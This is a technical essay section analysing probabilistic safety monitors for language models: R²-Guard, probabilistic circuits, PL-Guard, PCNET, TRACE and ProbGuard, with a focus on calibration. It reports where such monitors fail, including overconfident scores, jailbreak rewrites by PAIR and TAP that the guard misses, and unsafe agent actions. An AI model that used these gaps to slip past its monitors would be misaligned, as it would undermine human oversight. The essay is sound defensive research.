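
Suppose a text scores 0.6 for self-harm and 0.48 for unsafe, and the only rule is "self-harm implies unsafe". The rule has a weight of about 1.1, so satisfying it multiplies a world's factor by 3. A world breaks the rule only if self-harm is true and unsafe is false.

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Product of the scores | Rule satisfied | Factor |
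|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.4 × 0.52 = 0.208 | Yes | 0.624 |
| No | Yes | 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.192 | Yes | 0.576 |
| Yes | No | 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312 | No | 0.312 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.288 | Yes | 0.864 |

The factors add up to 2.376, of which 1.440 comes from the two unsafe worlds, so the probability that the text is unsafe is 1.440/2.376, or about 0.61. The rule has raised that probability from just below one half.

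If the self-harm score is 0.95, the same calculation gives 0.72. Suppose that the self-harm classifier is overconfident, as most guards in Liu and colleagues' tests were, and that only 60% of the texts it scores at 0.95 concern self-harm. The network still returns 0.72, but the corrected input would give 0.61. An operator who blocks above 0.7 would block this text because of the classifier's error, which the exact sum does not correct.

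Better inputs would not be enough to fix this. If k is the rule's multiplier and s the self-harm score, the rule multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by

k / (k − (k − 1)s)

This is at least 1 when the weight is positive. Suppose the original "unsafe" score is perfectly calibrated, so that 48% of the texts scored at 0.48 are unsafe. The rule raises the scores of some of these texts and leaves the rest at 0.48, so their average score rises above 0.48. Adding more direct rules with positive weights also pushes scores up. R²-Guard can therefore improve the ranking of texts while making a well-calibrated score less well calibrated.

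The coin-toss assumption can also inflate scores by counting the same evidence more than once. If three classifiers responded to the same words, each gave the text a self-harm score of 0.6, and each score had its own rule with a multiplier of 3, the probability of "unsafe" would rise from 0.48 to 0.81. Indirect rules can express some of these connections if someone writes them and gives them suitable weights.

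Kang and Li learn the rule weights either by real learning, which fits them to labelled texts, or by pseudo-learning, which uses simulated category scores instead of texts. Pseudo-learning draws each score at random between 0 and 1, discards draws that contradict the rules, and labels a draw unsafe if any category scores above 0.5. With five unrelated categories, an average of 31 in every 32 draws would be labelled unsafe, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic. Both methods improved on giving every rule a weight of 1, and real learning did best on the two datasets where Kang and Li compared them.

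### How a circuit avoids the long sum

Each additional variable doubles the number of worlds, so the full sum over n variables has 2ⁿ terms. Ten variables give 1,024 worlds, and 30 give more than a billion. If all the rules are direct, the full sum is unnecessary, because the categories are independent of each other once the value of "unsafe" is fixed, and the odds formula can be applied to one category at a time. Indirect rules make categories depend on each other, which makes the sum harder to split.

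Probabilistic circuits organise such calculations so that a computer can use any independence between variables. In *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, Peharz (2026) defines them as networks with three kinds of nodes. Leaves hold simple distributions, often over a single variable. Product nodes multiply their inputs, and sum nodes add their inputs using non-negative weights. If a sum node's weights add up to 1, it computes a weighted average. A node's scope is the set of variables its value depends on.

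A circuit is decomposable if the inputs to each product node have no variables in common. It is smooth if the inputs to each sum node all have the same scope. Here is a tiny circuit that meets both conditions, with W for "mentions a weapon" and H for "harmful":

P(W, H) = 0.1 × P₁(W) × P₁(H) + 0.9 × P₂(W) × P₂(H)

It mixes two kinds of traffic. In the first, which makes up 10% of requests, half mention a weapon and 40% are harmful. In the second, 10% mention a weapon and 1% are harmful.

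To find the probability that a request mentions a weapon, whether or not it is harmful, we add up the cases H = 0 and H = 1. In each branch, H appears in only one leaf, and the probabilities in that leaf add up to 1. We can therefore replace both H leaves with 1 and evaluate the circuit once: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14. The same replacement works in a circuit with thousands of variables, and evaluation time grows in proportion to the number of connections.

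A second pass, with W and H both set to 1, gives 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0209. Dividing this by 0.14 shows that 14.9% of requests that mention a weapon are harmful, compared with 4.9% of all requests. W and H are independent within each branch, but the circuit still captures the connection between them because a request that mentions a weapon is more likely to belong to the first kind of traffic, where harmful requests are more common.

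The shortcut requires both decomposability and smoothness. Without decomposability, a product node could multiply two leaves for the same fair coin. The correct sum over heads and tails would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, but replacing both leaves with 1 would give 1. Without smoothness, a sum node could give equal weight to one branch with W and H and another with only W. Summing over H would then count the second branch twice, so the correct total would be 1.5, but the shortcut would give 1. Decomposability is the more serious restriction. Peharz regards smoothness as somewhat cosmetic, because a circuit that lacks it either can be repaired or does not represent a valid distribution.

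Circuits that meet these conditions can in principle represent any distribution, but some distributions that other models describe compactly would need an exponentially large circuit. A designer may therefore have to use a simpler distribution, such as a hidden Markov model in place of a language model.

### What R²-Guard's circuit leaves out

Kang and Li offer a faster variant of R²-Guard that they call a probabilistic circuit. Their algorithm builds a graph of the categories, linked by the implications between them, and splits it into clusters with few links between them. It runs a small Markov logic network on the first cluster together with "unsafe", feeds the resulting probability into the second cluster as the new "unsafe" score, and repeats this until the last cluster gives the final probability.

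Reasoning through the clusters in turn is exact if no rule connects two clusters. Each cluster multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by some number, and the product of these numbers is the same as in the full sum. A smooth and decomposable circuit could do the same calculation, with a sum node for the two values of "unsafe" and product nodes that combine the clusters. The approximation comes from cutting the graph, which removes the effect of any rule that links categories in different clusters.

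For example, suppose two categories score 0.6 each, "unsafe" scores 0.48, and both categories imply "unsafe". A third rule says that the two categories exclude each other, and each rule has a multiplier of 3. The full sum gives 0.68. If the two categories end up in different clusters, the exclusion rule is lost and the result rises to 0.72. Losing an implication between categories can instead lower the result.

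In Kang and Li's example, a text about self-harm after a drunken sexual encounter scores 0.48 for "unsafe" and lower for each of three categories. The full network raises the "unsafe" score to 0.63, and the circuit variant raises it to 0.65. If both use the same weights, the 0.02 difference comes from the rules that the clustering cut. It is much smaller than the 0.11 difference that one overconfident classifier made in the two-variable example.

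In theory, the circuit can make reasoning much faster. With 30 categories, the full sum has over two billion terms, while five clusters of six categories require only 5 × 2⁷ = 640. In Kang and Li's 2024 tests, reasoning took 0.1123 seconds per text with the full network and 0.0062 seconds with the circuit. But the classifiers took most of the time, so the total fell only from 1.45 to 1.35 seconds. The saving matters more for a monitor with many more categories or much faster classifiers.

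### Better ranking, unknown calibration

Kang and Li tested R²-Guard on five public datasets and on their own benchmark, TwinSafety. TwinSafety pairs sentences that differ by only a few words but are not equally harmful, such as a question about killing everyone with knives in a video game and the same question about a village. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends only on how the scores rank the texts. The averages below are calculated from the 2025 results, using the circuit variant for the rows that involve rules.

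| Method | Five public datasets | TwinSafety | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis Permissive alone | 0.843 | 0.773 | 0.831 |
| Highest score from any classifier | 0.871 | 0.642 | 0.833 |
| Direct rules only | 0.876 | 0.661 | 0.841 |
| Indirect rules only | 0.416 | 0.534 | 0.436 |
| Direct and indirect rules | 0.902 | 0.780 | 0.882 |

The full network also averaged 0.882, so cutting the graph did not noticeably harm the ranking. Indirect rules are useless alone because nothing connects them to "unsafe", but combined with direct rules they account for most of the improvement. This supports Kang and Li's view that relations between categories contain useful information.

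The comparison probably makes the rules look somewhat better than they are. Nearly half of R²-Guard's total gain over simply taking the highest classifier score comes from TwinSafety, where the highest score does much worse than Aegis alone. Taking the highest score lets a single false alarm decide the result. R²-Guard avoids this, but on TwinSafety it is only slightly better than Aegis. A fairer test of the rules would compare R²-Guard with an ordinary regression that learns how much weight to give each classifier, but none of the eleven rival methods in the main comparison is such a regression.

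Kang and Li also tested harmful requests disguised by several jailbreak methods. With a threshold of 0.5, both variants of R²-Guard caught about 99% on average, compared with 75% for the highest-score method and 62% for Llama Guard. Two other attacks were more successful. In the 2024 results, the circuit variant caught 58% of requests rewritten by PAIR and 37% of those rewritten by TAP. Kang and Li point out that these two methods sometimes make the request less harmful, for example by replacing a gun with a water gun, so some of the misses are not errors.

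All the requests in these jailbreak tests were harmful, so a monitor that flagged everything would have caught 100% of them. Direct rules with positive weights can only raise scores, so the tests cannot show how much of the improvement comes from recognising attacks and how much from flagging more texts in general. An operator would need the false-alarm rate at the same threshold to decide whether the change is worthwhile.

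Kang and Li did not measure calibration. They report no Brier score or ECE, so they have not shown that content with a risk score of 0.63 is harmful 63% of the time.

### Rules that a reader can inspect

Later systems have used logic for other kinds of monitoring. *ShieldAgent* (2025), for example, checks the actions of AI agents against explicit safety policies. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows a design close to R²-Guard's. A language model scores statements about a request and its response, such as "the request is harmful" or "the response refuses", using the tokens "True" and "False", just as a guard model uses "safe" and "unsafe". PL-Guard passes these scores to ProbLog, a programming language for logical rules with uncertain facts, and uses the result to decide whether the response needs rewriting.

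Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on XSTest, with another language model as the judge. Without a guard, the tested model gave harmful help on 22.0% of unsafe prompts and refused 2.0% of safe ones. With PL-Guard, these rates were 0.5% and 14.4%. A simpler setup, in which a language model checked the response against a written safety policy without ProbLog, had rates of 6.0% and 5.2%. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, PL-Guard is better than the simpler setup if harmful help is more than about 1.7 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. If only one prompt in 100 is unsafe, harmful help has to be more than about 166 times as bad for PL-Guard to be better.

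Explicit rules make errors easier to trace. In one case, a user asked how to obtain another person's official record, and the model gave procedural advice. PL-Guard assigned probabilities of 0.060 to the request being harmful, 0.107 to the response being harmful, and 0.006 to harmful help, so it did not intervene. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that the logic was consistent but the inputs failed to capture the privacy risk. They also note that sending the user to the proper government office was arguably safe, regardless of the benchmark's label.

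The figure of 0.006 also depends on the assumption that the harmfulness of the request and that of the response are independent, since it comes from multiplying 0.060 by 0.107. They clearly are not independent, because harmful instructions usually follow harmful requests. If every harmful request in such cases received a harmful response, the probability would be 0.060, ten times as high. Calibrating each judgment separately would not correct this.

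PL-Guard's designers also chose to act only on the most strongly supported rule, rather than on the total probability that any rule has been broken. Eight independent rules with a probability of 0.1 each would give a total of 0.57, enough to pass a threshold of 0.5 although no single violation is likely. More detailed policies would then raise more alarms just because they have more rules. Using only one rule makes PL-Guard's behaviour more stable, but the number that triggers a rewrite is not an estimate of the chance that something is wrong. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that the input scores "are not calibrated" and propose to test temperature scaling and similar corrections.

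### Unusual activations as a warning sign

Circuits can also model a language model's activations directly. In *Hallucination as an Anomaly*, Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026) built PCNET, a detector for hallucinations (fluent but false answers). They assume that the activations behind true answers cluster together, so activations far from the cluster suggest an error.

PCNET uses a small neural network to compress the activations from the language model's final layer, which may be 4,096 numbers, to 128. A circuit then computes the probability density at this point, which is high where the training examples of true answers lie close together and low where they are sparse. The risk score is the negative logarithm of the density, so unusual points get high scores. The calculation requires no sampling and takes less than 2% as much computation as one layer of the language model.

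Nielsen and colleagues trained the compression network and the circuit together on 250 true and 250 hallucinated answers. One part of the training objective raises the density of true answers. The other adds a penalty whenever the log density of a true answer does not exceed that of a hallucinated one by at least 5. PCNET is therefore partly a conventional classifier, because it learns from hallucinated answers as well as true ones.

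The following table gives its AUROC on four question-answering datasets. The last column shows the average for HaloScope, the strongest of the four rival methods overall.

| Model | CoQA | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Average | HaloScope average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
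| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

PCNET performs very well on the first three datasets but much worse on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception may process it much like a fact, so its activations may not look unusual. For the smallest model, PCNET's F1 score on TruthfulQA was 0.69. Flagging every answer as hallucinated would have scored 0.67, because half of them were.

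Nielsen and colleagues also used the PCNET detector to decide which answers to correct. Applying their correction method to every answer damaged 53.7% of the answers that had been right. Applying it selectively with PCNET protected 79.3% of correct answers on average. These results show the detector's practical value better than its AUROC does, although they also depend on the correction method and on a test set with equal numbers of true and false answers.

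### Why a density is not a probability of error

PCNET's scores are negative log densities, not estimates of how likely an answer is to be wrong. In one of Nielsen and colleagues' examples, a model recommends antibiotics for a viral infection and the score is 7.41. The corrected answer scores −2.31, which corresponds to a density of about 10. A density can exceed 1 because it measures probability per unit of space. Doubling all 128 numbers the circuit models, and adjusting the circuit to match, would raise every score by 128 × ln 2, or about 89, without making any answer less reliable.

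Even a correctly scaled density describes only how common certain activations are among true answers. The operator wants to know the probability that an answer with those activations is wrong, which by Bayes' rule also depends on the density among hallucinated answers and the base rate of hallucinations. Suppose that 10% of answers are hallucinated and a point has a density of 0.001 among true answers. The probability of an error is 53% if the point's density among hallucinated answers is 0.01, but only 1.1% if that density is 0.0001.

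PCNET also differs from an ordinary density in that each leaf multiplies its log density by a learned number between 0 and 1, which raises the density to that power. The result generally no longer adds up to 1 over all possible values. For a standard normal distribution and a power of one half, for example, the total is 2.24. Nielsen and colleagues therefore call the final output unnormalised. A constant error of this kind does not affect the ranking, but it means the output cannot be read as a true density.

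The circuit may also be simpler than it appears. Nielsen and colleagues describe one leaf for each of the 128 numbers and assume that the circuit is smooth and decomposable. Under these conditions, every sum node averages identical inputs, so the circuit reduces to the product of its leaves and treats the 128 numbers as independent. The tiny circuit for weapons and harm could represent a connection between them only because it had two different leaves for each variable. If PCNET follows the description exactly, its good results come more from the learned compression than from the circuit.

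An operator could turn PCNET's scores into probabilities by fitting Platt scaling on labelled answers and then correcting for the base rate. Nielsen and colleagues report only AUROC and F1 for detection, so it is unclear how well this would work.

A circuit could instead model the activations together with a true-or-false label and compute the probability of an error directly. This would be the right kind of number, but it might still be badly calibrated. *Probabilistic Circuits for Uncertainty Quantification*, a 2026 review in ICLR Blogposts, explains that circuits usually learn to fit the joint distribution of all their variables. With 128 activations and one label, most of the training objective concerns the activations, so a circuit can fit the data well overall and still misjudge the label. The review proposes a correction that transforms a circuit's inputs using held-out data and keeps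 its calculations exact, but it describes the method only in outline.

### Overconfidence on unfamiliar data

Ventola, Braun and colleagues (2023) showed in *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know* that circuits can fail to recognise data unlike anything they saw in training, though researchers had often assumed they would recognise it. They trained a circuit to read the digits in photos of house numbers and then gave it pictures of other things, such as rooms and animals. To detect unfamiliar pictures, they used the entropy of the circuit's answer, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly over the digits and low when one digit dominates. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the house numbers, the circuit rejected only 24% of the pictures from LSUN, a collection of scenes, and confidently read digits in most of the others.

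Exact calculation can produce such confidence. Suppose a photo of a sofa has a density of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ under the circuit's model of the digit 3 and 10⁻⁵¹⁰ under its model of each of the other digits. Both densities are low enough to show that the photo isn't a house number. But Bayes' rule uses only their ratio to choose between digits, so the digit 3 gets a probability of over 99.99%. That answer is right if the picture must show a digit. A monitor that has to choose between known categories of attack could make the same mistake with a new kind of request.

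Checking the density itself is an unreliable alternative. Ventola and colleagues cite earlier work in which other density models also failed to separate familiar from unfamiliar data. PCNET might have this problem too. A true answer on an unfamiliar subject could look unusual, and a familiar misconception could look normal.

Ventola and colleagues' remedy builds on dropout, a technique that randomly disconnects parts of a network. Running a network many times with different parts missing shows how much its answer varies, and a large variation suggests that the answer is unreliable. Their method, tractable dropout inference, calculates this variation in a circuit in a single pass. If each input Nᵢ to a sum node, with weight wᵢ, stays connected with probability q and drops out with probability p = 1 − q, the mean and variance of the node are

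E[S] = q Σᵢ wᵢ E[Nᵢ]

Var[S] = q Σᵢ wᵢ² (Var[Nᵢ] + p E[Nᵢ]²) + q² Σ wᵢwⱼ Cov[Nᵢ, Nⱼ]

where the last sum runs over all pairs of different inputs. Product nodes have similar formulas, and the circuit passes means and variances upward from the leaves.

In the small circuit above, the probability of a harmful request that mentions a weapon was 0.0209. Almost all of it, 0.0200, came from the first kind of traffic. With a dropout probability of 0.1, the mean falls to 0.0188 and the standard deviation is 0.0060. If both kinds of traffic had contributed equally to the same total, the standard deviation would have been 0.0044. The method therefore gives a more uncertain answer when that answer depends heavily on a few parts of the circuit.

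This made the circuit much better at detecting unfamiliar pictures. The table shows the area under the curve for the share of unfamiliar pictures detected at each threshold, where higher is better.

| Unfamiliar pictures | Ordinary circuit | With dropout inference |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 29.3 | 64.6 |
| CINIC | 29.9 | 66.1 |
| LSUN | 30.3 | 81.8 |

The error rates at particular thresholds are more useful for making a decision. At one of its best settings, the ordinary circuit wrongly rejected 28.7% of house numbers and wrongly accepted 21.8% of LSUN pictures. Dropout inference reduced these errors to 13.2% and 10.2% at a mid-range threshold. The circuit's uncertainty also increased as Ventola and colleagues rotated handwritten digits or added noise and other distortions to the house numbers.

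Only part of the calculation is exact. When branches share nodes further down, the covariance between them may have no simple formula. One then has to use a special structure, accept upper and lower bounds, or copy the shared nodes, which makes the circuit larger. Ventola and colleagues also use a Taylor expansion to approximate the mean and variance of each digit's probability, because that probability is a ratio of two uncertain quantities.

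The uncertainty also depends on the dropout probability, which the developer chooses. Ventola and colleagues used 0.1 for the house numbers and 0.2 for the handwritten digits. In the small example, increasing it from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the standard deviation from 0.0060 to 0.0080, although the evidence is the same. This uncertainty is best treated as another risk score, with a threshold chosen on held-out data. It can help an operator decide which unfamiliar cases to escalate, but the tests covered only images, and a monitor for text or activations would need separate tests. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proposes another way to detect unfamiliar data, using a circuit to define a measure of distance between cases.

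## TRACE: computing the chance of future toxicity exactly in a simpler model

To stop a language model before it writes anything harmful, a monitor would need to estimate how likely the unfinished text is to end up toxic. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, calculate this probability exactly, but for a simpler model that approximates the language model. At each step, their system, TRACE, uses the result to lower the probability of tokens that are likely to lead to toxicity.

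### A sum over every possible ending

The chance of future toxicity is an average over everything the model might write next. If a classifier gives each finished text a probability s(x₁…xₙ) of being nontoxic, then after t tokens

P(nontoxic | x₁…xₜ) = Σ P(xₜ₊₁…xₙ | x₁…xₜ) × s(x₁…xₙ)

where the sum runs over all possible continuations. Weng and colleagues call this the expected attribute probability, and the attribute here is nontoxicity. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of toxicity. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations of 20 tokens.

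Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, explain why there is no efficient way to compute this sum exactly. A language model's probability for each token depends on all the tokens before it, so little of the computation for one continuation can be reused for another. Even the chance that a text will end in the word "love" is intractable to compute. A neural classifier adds a second difficulty because its score can't be updated efficiently as each new token arrives. TRACE avoids both problems by replacing the language model with a hidden Markov model and the neural classifier with a much simpler one.

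### The forward and backward passes

A hidden Markov model generates text by moving between hidden states. At each step it picks a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current one, then emits a token with probabilities that depend only on the new state. The current state therefore contains everything from the past that the model can use to predict later tokens. Hidden Markov models are a special case of probabilistic circuits.

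Weng and colleagues sampled 10 million texts from GPT-2 Large and fitted a hidden Markov model with 4,096 states to them. On one graphics processor, the sampling took about 18 hours and the fitting about 2. This step, called distillation, needs to be done only once per language model.

Their classifier gives every token in the vocabulary a weight w between 0 and 1, and multiplies the weights of all the tokens in a text:

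s(x₁…xₙ) = w(x₁) × w(x₂) × … × w(xₙ)

TRACE fits the weights to scores from Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier. Fitting takes about ten seconds, so an operator could quickly add another kind of content and keep the same hidden Markov model.

The calculation has a backward and a forward part. Let Bₜ(z) be the expected product of the weights of all tokens after position t, if the model is in state z at that position. At the end of the text no tokens remain, so Bₙ(z) = 1. Earlier values follow from later ones:

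Bₜ(z) = Σ P(z′ | z) × g(z′) × Bₜ₊₁(z′)

The sum runs over all next states z′, and g(z′) is the average weight of a token emitted from state z′. The recursion works because the future depends on the past only through the state, and because the classifier is a product of token weights, so each weight can be averaged separately.

The forward part works out which state the model is probably in. Let Aₜ(z) be the joint probability of the tokens so far and the current state z. Each new token updates it:

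Aₜ(z) = P(xₜ | z) × Σ P(z | z′) × Aₜ₋₁(z′)

Here z′ is the previous state. Dividing each Aₜ(z) by their total gives P(z | x₁…xₜ), and the two parts combine into

P(nontoxic | x₁…xₜ) = w(x₁) × … × w(xₜ) × Σ P(z | x₁…xₜ) × Bₜ(z)

The values of B do not depend on the text so far, so TRACE computes them once and stores them. Computing them takes on the order of n(h² + hV) operations for h states and a vocabulary of V tokens, and each new token adds on the order of h² + hV. For 4,096 states and GPT-2's vocabulary, h² + hV is about 223 million, which is small compared with the language model's own computation per token.

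### An example with two states

Suppose a model has a calm state and a hostile one. The calm state persists with probability 0.9 and emits a harmful token with probability 0.01. The hostile state persists with probability 0.8 and emits a harmful token with probability 0.3. If harmful tokens have weight 0 and all others have weight 1, the average weight g is 0.99 in the calm state and 0.7 in the hostile one.

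From the calm state, the chance that the next token is harmless is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.961. From the hostile state, it is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.758. For two tokens, the recursion reuses these results:

From calm: 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.961 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.758 = 0.909

From hostile: 0.2 × 0.99 × 0.961 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.758 = 0.615

Subtracting from 1 gives the chance of at least one harmful token:

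| Tokens ahead | From calm | From hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 24.2% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 38.5% |
| 20 | 75.5% | 86.8% |

Over 20 tokens, the model can take more than a million paths through the two states. The recursion covers all of them in 20 rounds.

Now suppose the language model is choosing between "thanks" and "whatever", and that the next state is calm with probability 0.8 and hostile with probability 0.2. The calm state emits "thanks" with probability 0.04 and "whatever" with probability 0.01, and in the hostile state these probabilities are swapped. After "thanks", the forward update raises the probability of the calm state to 94%, and the chance of a harmful token among the next two is 10.8%. After "whatever", the two states are equally likely and the chance is 23.8%.

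TRACE multiplies the language model's probability for each token by the expected attribute probability, here 0.892 for "thanks" and 0.762 for "whatever". By Bayes' rule, this would give the right distribution for nontoxic text if the expected attribute probabilities were correct for the language model. If the language model gave the two words equal probability, TRACE would choose "thanks" over "whatever" 54% of the time. Neither word is harmful in itself, but TRACE favours "thanks" because it is less likely to lead to harmful text.

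### Less toxic text at little extra cost

Weng and colleagues tested TRACE on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings, and generated 25 continuations per prompt. They used 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 Large and 1,000 for Google's Gemma-2B. The first column of figures shows the share of prompts with at least one continuation that Perspective scored 0.5 or higher for toxicity. The second shows the highest toxicity score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is according to another language model, and lower values usually mean more fluent writing.

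| Model and method | Any toxic output | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, no steering | 0.254 | 0.385 | 25.57 |
| GPT-2 Large, DPO | 0.026 | 0.180 | 21.59 |
| GPT-2 Large, TRACE | 0.026 | 0.187 | 27.51 |
| GPT-2 Large, TRACE with decoding transformation | 0.016 | 0.163 | 29.83 |
| Gemma-2B, no steering | 0.23 | 0.359 | 15.75 |
| Gemma-2B, DPO | 0.06 | 0.222 | 14.39 |
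| Gemma-2B, TRACE, 1 million training texts | 0.03 | 0.195 | 16.78 |
| Gemma-2B, TRACE, 10 million training texts | 0.02 | 0.189 | 17.68 |

DPO (direct preference optimisation) retrains the language model on pairs of better and worse outputs. It matched basic TRACE on GPT-2 Large, but its text was less varied, which may partly explain its low perplexity. TRACE kept the original model's variety and took about 1.1 times as long to generate text. Methods guided by other trained language models took two to three times as long, and one that repeatedly samples and revises whole texts took 15 to 20 times as long.

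Training Gemma's hidden Markov model on ten times as many texts lowered both toxicity measures. The drop from 0.03 to 0.02 is only about ten of the 1,000 prompts, and perplexity rose slightly. The result fits the idea that imitating the language model more closely gives better control, but it is weak evidence on its own.

Weng and colleagues used Perspective's scores both to train TRACE's classifier and to evaluate the results, which favours TRACE. They therefore also had GPT-4o-mini rate Gemma's outputs from 1 (toxic) to 5 (nontoxic). The average was 4.39 without steering, 4.65 with DPO and 4.69 with TRACE. By this measure, TRACE also reduced toxicity, but it was barely better than DPO.

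TRACE also did better than GeDi and FUDGE, two older methods that train neural networks to guide the text. Weng and colleagues take this as a sign that exact lookahead with a simple classifier can beat rough lookahead with a better one. That may be right, but the methods differ in many ways, and none of the comparisons changes only the lookahead method with the same classifier.

### Why good steering does not make a good risk estimate

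TRACE is a steering method, and Weng and colleagues did not test it as a calibrated monitor. Success at steering is poor evidence of calibration, because basic TRACE depends only on the candidate tokens' relative chances of leading to nontoxic text. Suppose every candidate has a 0.9 chance of leading to nontoxic text, but TRACE estimates 0.45. The error cancels when TRACE rescales the token probabilities to add up to 1, so it doesn't affect the generated text. A monitor that used the same estimate would report a 55% risk of toxicity when the true risk was 10%.

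The form of the classifier makes such errors likely. No weight is above 1, so the product can never rise as a text gets longer. If every token in a harmless text has a weight of 0.99, its nontoxicity score is 0.82 after 20 tokens and 0.37 after 100. The decline matters little for steering, which compares texts of the same length, but a monitor with a fixed threshold would flag almost any text that is long enough.

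Weng and colleagues also deliberately change the scores to improve control. Before fitting the toxicity weights, they multiply the log odds of Perspective's nontoxicity score by 10 and add 3. This turns a score of 0.6 into 0.999, 0.4 into 0.26, and 0.2 into 0.00002. Even in the basic version of TRACE, the weights are therefore fitted to scores much more extreme than Perspective's.

The decoding transformation makes a similar change while the language model is writing. It multiplies the log odds of the expected attribute probability by a chosen number, up to 1.8 in one experiment. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 of leading to nontoxic text, a multiplier of 1.8 changes them to 0.019 and 0.076. TRACE then favours the safer token by about four to one instead of two to one, which explains why control improves. But if the original probabilities were right, the new ones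 overstate the risk of toxicity. The same multiplier can also weaken the preference for the safer token when the probabilities are higher, as when it changes 0.8 and 0.9 to 0.92 and 0.98.

An operator could fit a correction such as Platt scaling to TRACE's output, as they could with a guard model's score. Because TRACE's score falls as the text gets longer, the correction would probably have to account for length.

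*ProbGuard* (unrelated to another guard of the same name) already uses a similar calculation to monitor AI agents. It represents an agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Counts of how often recorded agents moved from one situation to another give the frequencies that define a Markov chain, which is like a hidden Markov model except that the states are visible. The monitor computes the probability that the chain will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

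In household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. A stricter version that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but more tasks went unfinished. These results show that the computed probability can support useful decisions, but not that it is calibrated. In one example, the stove came on in 31 of 184 recorded transitions, or 16.85%. If the transitions are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 23%, and the answer from an exact calculation with the chain is also subject to that uncertainty.

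### Two approximations

TRACE's sum is exact for the hidden Markov model and the product of weights. It differs from the true chance of toxicity because the hidden Markov model only approximates the language model, and because toxicity is not actually a product of separate weights for each token.

The second problem shows up in sentences like "I don't hate you, I love you" and "I don't love you, I hate you", which get the same score from a product of weights because they contain the same words. Weng and colleagues measured how closely their classifier could match Perspective's scores. Its cross-entropy was 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural classifier. Better lookahead cannot close this gap, because the classifier would make the same mistakes on a finished text.

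Ahmed and colleagues make the opposite compromise and keep a neural classifier. For each candidate token, their method samples one possible continuation and considers texts similar to it. It treats the tokens in these texts as independent, which makes it easy to calculate their average embedding, the list of numbers that represents a text inside the classifier. It then estimates the average score from the classifier's slope at the sampled text:

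average score ≈ score of sample + slope × (average embedding − embedding of sample)

They tested this on Llama-3.2 1B with 400 prompts and ten continuations each. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 37.25% to 0.25%. Generating several texts and keeping the least toxic lowered it to 2.75%. In both cases, the same classifier steered the text and judged it. Ahmed's method is very effective at lowering its classifier's toxicity scores, but its estimates are not reliable probabilities either, and a straight-line approximation can even give values below 0 or above 1.

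The second approximation is unnecessary for formal rules. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) extends exact lookahead to grammars such as those of programming languages, where a program can decide with certainty whether a text follows the rules. The method can block every token that would make a valid text impossible, so the output is valid even if the hidden Markov model is a poor imitation of the language model. No comparable guarantee exists for toxicity, because it depends on meaning.

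The first approximation remains even then. Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, estimate the probability that a text will satisfy a pattern, such as a keyword appearing on both sides of the word "and". They prove a bound on the error of their estimate and set it to 10%. In 232 cases where they could compute the exact answer, the largest error was about 0.3%. But these exact answers are for a hidden Markov model with 128 states, and they state that the bound does not cover the difference between that model and the language model.

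### How close the simpler model has come

A hidden Markov model can miss changes in the text that matter. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on text beginning "they fired the coach after just one". Replacing "coach" with "employee" barely changed the model's predictions, although "season" and "game" are much more likely to come next when the person fired is a coach.

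Missing such a change would also distort a risk estimate. Suppose that in the two-state example, a phrase in the text should raise the probability of the hostile state from 10% to 50%, but the model leaves it at 10%. The estimated chance of a harmful token within two steps would then be 12.0% instead of 23.8%, so an operator who intervened at 20% would let the text continue.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues, who include the three researchers behind TRACE, replace the forward part of the calculation with a small neural layer trained to predict the hidden state from the language model's internal representation of the text. The backward part stays the same, so the sum over continuations is still exact for the combined model. This adds little computation because the language model has already computed the representation, and a single forward step then covers all candidate tokens.

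This neural hidden Markov model predicts the language model's continuations better than an ordinary one does. Its perplexity is 10% to 15% lower overall and 60% lower for the next token. The advantage shrinks for tokens further ahead, where the text so far has less direct influence.

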